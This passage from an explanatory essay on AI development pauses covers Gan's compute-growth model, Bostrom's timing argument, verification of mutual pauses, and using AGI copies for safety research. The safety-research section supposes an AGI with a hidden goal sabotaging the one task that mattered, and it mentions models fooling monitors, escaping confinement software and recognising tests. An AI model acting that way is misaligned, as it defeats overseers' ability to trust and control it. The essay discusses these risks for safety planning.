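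During a pause, F stays constant but K keeps growing. After 12 months, the developer has four times as much computing power and moves through every later level twice as fast as it would without the pause. The table applies Gan's equation to pauses at the start and halfway up the scale.

| Length and timing of the pause | Months from restart to the end | Net delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18.0 from the start, 2.9 from halfway | 0 |
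| 12 months, at the start | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 months, at the start | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 12 months, halfway | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| 24 months, halfway | 0.8 | 21.9 |

A one-year pause at AGI delays superintelligence by only about five months. People get 12 quiet months but lose almost seven from the period that follows, when the systems are more dangerous. That may still be worthwhile if they use the pause well, but if they spend it waiting for clearer evidence, they will have less time to respond when the evidence comes.

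Slow training would have a similar effect if chips kept arriving. The chips in a long run are busy, but new ones could go into experiments, copies or the next run. At Gan's growth rate, a company has 1.4 times as much computing power after a three-month run and four times as much after a 12-month one. It could use the increase to make the next run shorter or its result better, so a long delay before one model could be followed by a short one. This wouldn't happen if training was slow because chips were scarce. The effect would also be smaller if companies bought fewer chips during a pause, but Gan assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever developers do.

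Gan also separates two kinds of danger. One builds up every month that a model of a given ability is in use. The other arises only when someone creates a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows. A pause removes the second kind but not the first. Similarly, while a company waits for a training run to finish, copies of its existing model could still cause a catastrophe.

### When to pause

Bostrom argues for a short pause once AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely. Safety researchers could then study the AGI itself and get its help, instead of working on weaker systems that may differ from it. He therefore expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, then about a year of slower but still fast progress, then several years at the pace before AGI, and very slow progress after that. In most of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years,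 and it can even be worth reaching AGI sooner to start the period of rapid safety progress.

These phases are assumptions, since nobody has yet had an AGI to study. The recommended lengths also depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and some might live much longer if superintelligence transformed medicine. He apparently wrote in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should be willing to wait longer for a given reduction in risk.

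Bostrom's phases offer some support for slow training. If the next run took three or four months, it would cover much of the period in which safety research would be most productive, without anyone having to agree on a pause. But the company would have to use those months to study its AGI, and competition would push it to put copies of the AGI to work on a successor instead.

Gan's equation gives another reason to pause late. A pause halfway up the scale would cause a net delay of most of its length, because little would remain for the extra chips to speed up. But the chance to pause late is easy to miss, because people would have less than three months from the halfway point to notice where they were, agree to stop and do so. If agreement alone took three months, they would have to start negotiating before they had the evidence. If they did pause for a year, everything left after the restart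 would take about six weeks.

If one country pauses alone, that could also backfire. In one of Gan's scenarios, a leading country limits the monthly risk from its own AI, which slows it down mainly near the end. The chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance of a catastrophe anywhere rises from 80% to 97%, because a less careful rival catches up while both have very powerful systems. These percentages are illustrative and are not forecasts.

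Bostrom lists other ways pauses can go wrong. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and leave people less willing to try again. It may also move the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes.

### Pausing together with a rival

If two rival countries paused together, neither would fall behind, but each would have to detect cheating in time to respond. In Gan's main example, one country is six months behind the other. It would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because most of its progress comes from learning what the leader has done, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But chips accumulate during the pause, so after a year a secret programme would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, even though the visible gap had not changed.

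The chance of catching a cheat in time is

1 − e^(−mw),

where w is the number of months before it catches up and m is how intensively the countries monitor each other, measured in expected detections per month. As w shrinks, m has to rise, and monitoring costs money. In the example, both countries find the agreement worth its cost until month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, that date would move to month 31.8. If both countries also committed to equal amounts of safety research, and could verify it, cooperation would be safer and the agreement could last until month 25.5.

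Each month the leader needs to restart its own programme after discovering a breach shortens the agreement by about four months. The agreement's last date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if restarting takes one month, and to month 10.9 if it takes two.

The exact dates mean little because they depend on Gan's assumptions about how much each country values survival and control, and about the cost of monitoring. At the start, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would get away with it about two times in three. The more general result, that growing computing power leaves less and less time to respond, requires only a steady increase in chips. This is a problem for plans such as the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Limiting chip production or the number of chips would address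 the cause directly.

### Copies as safety researchers

AI labour might make even a short window useful. If a company had thousands of copies of an AGI that it could trust, it could assign them to safety research during the next training run and get years of work done in months.

Gan's model gives some idea of what more computing power alone could achieve. At full speed, the developer spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. In a pause it could spend all 55% on safety, 11 times as much as before. Half of the progress in Gan's formula needs no computing power and the other half grows with its square root, so safety research would go

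0.5 + 0.5 × √11 = 2.2

times as fast. A year of safety research at the ordinary pace reduces the danger at every later level to 36% of what it would have been. At the faster pace, a year would reduce it to 11%. The calculation assumes that stronger models are no better at safety research than weaker ones, so a talented AGI could do more.

Developers would be relying on the AGI to help them work out whether an AGI can be trusted. If it had a hidden goal, it could do excellent work on most tasks and leave a flaw in the one that mattered. Every copy would share the goal, so having copies check each other would be a weak safeguard. AISI judged in December that alignment is not solved and that developers could not guarantee their current systems would behave as intended.

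Developers can get some of the benefit with less trust. They can ask models for work that is easy to check, such as finding ways to fool a monitor or fixing bugs in the software that confines an agent. They can also have an older, weaker model look for sabotage. Other work is much harder to check, such as an argument that a superintelligence would keep its goals as it learned. Designing good tests for new models also takes judgment, and METR found that the best recent model was only borderline at designing them.

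Human review would also remain a bottleneck. If 10,000 copies of an AI each wrote one research report a week and 100 experts each checked one report every working day, the experts would get through 5% of them. They could ask the copies to choose the most important 5%, but then they would have to trust that choice. The same copies could also speed up capability research, perhaps by more, since its results are easier to measure. AI labour would therefore improve safety relative to capability only if a company gave safety a larger share of the work, as it could during a pause.

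### What people can settle beforehand

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that people can't leave every problem to future AI. Some challenges will arrive before there is an aligned superintelligence to help with them, and some solutions work only if people begin early. For example, countries or companies may agree to share power after AGI while none of them knows who will lead, but once one of them is ahead, it would have much less reason to agree.

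The paper predicts that AI will compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people still think and negotiate at their usual speed. If the last century had happened ten times faster, for example, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the US would have taken a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

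AI advisers could help leaders understand a situation faster, but legislatures would still work to their usual schedules. Forethought therefore recommends building tools for better decisions now, removing rules that prevent governments from using advanced AI, and teaching decision-makers about an intelligence explosion before they face one. It also proposes spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, so that no single group could easily seize control.

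Reaching agreement is usually the step that people can shorten most by preparing. A government could decide in advance which test results would stop a training run, who would give the order and under what law, and what a company would have to show before it resumed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no agreed threshold and had to rely on export controls for its authority. The executive order did begin some of this preparation. According to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, it provides for a government benchmark to determine when a model has become dangerous, though the same section rules out mandatory licensing.

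A threshold set in advance could turn out to measure the wrong thing, especially if models recognise the test, so someone would need the authority to revise it quickly. The threshold's value would also depend on whether leaders obeyed it. Bostrom makes the same point about safety tests, which help only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results change their decision. Companies and governments could test whether leaders would comply by rehearsing now, for example by interrupting a real training run for a week when a test result crosses an agreed line.
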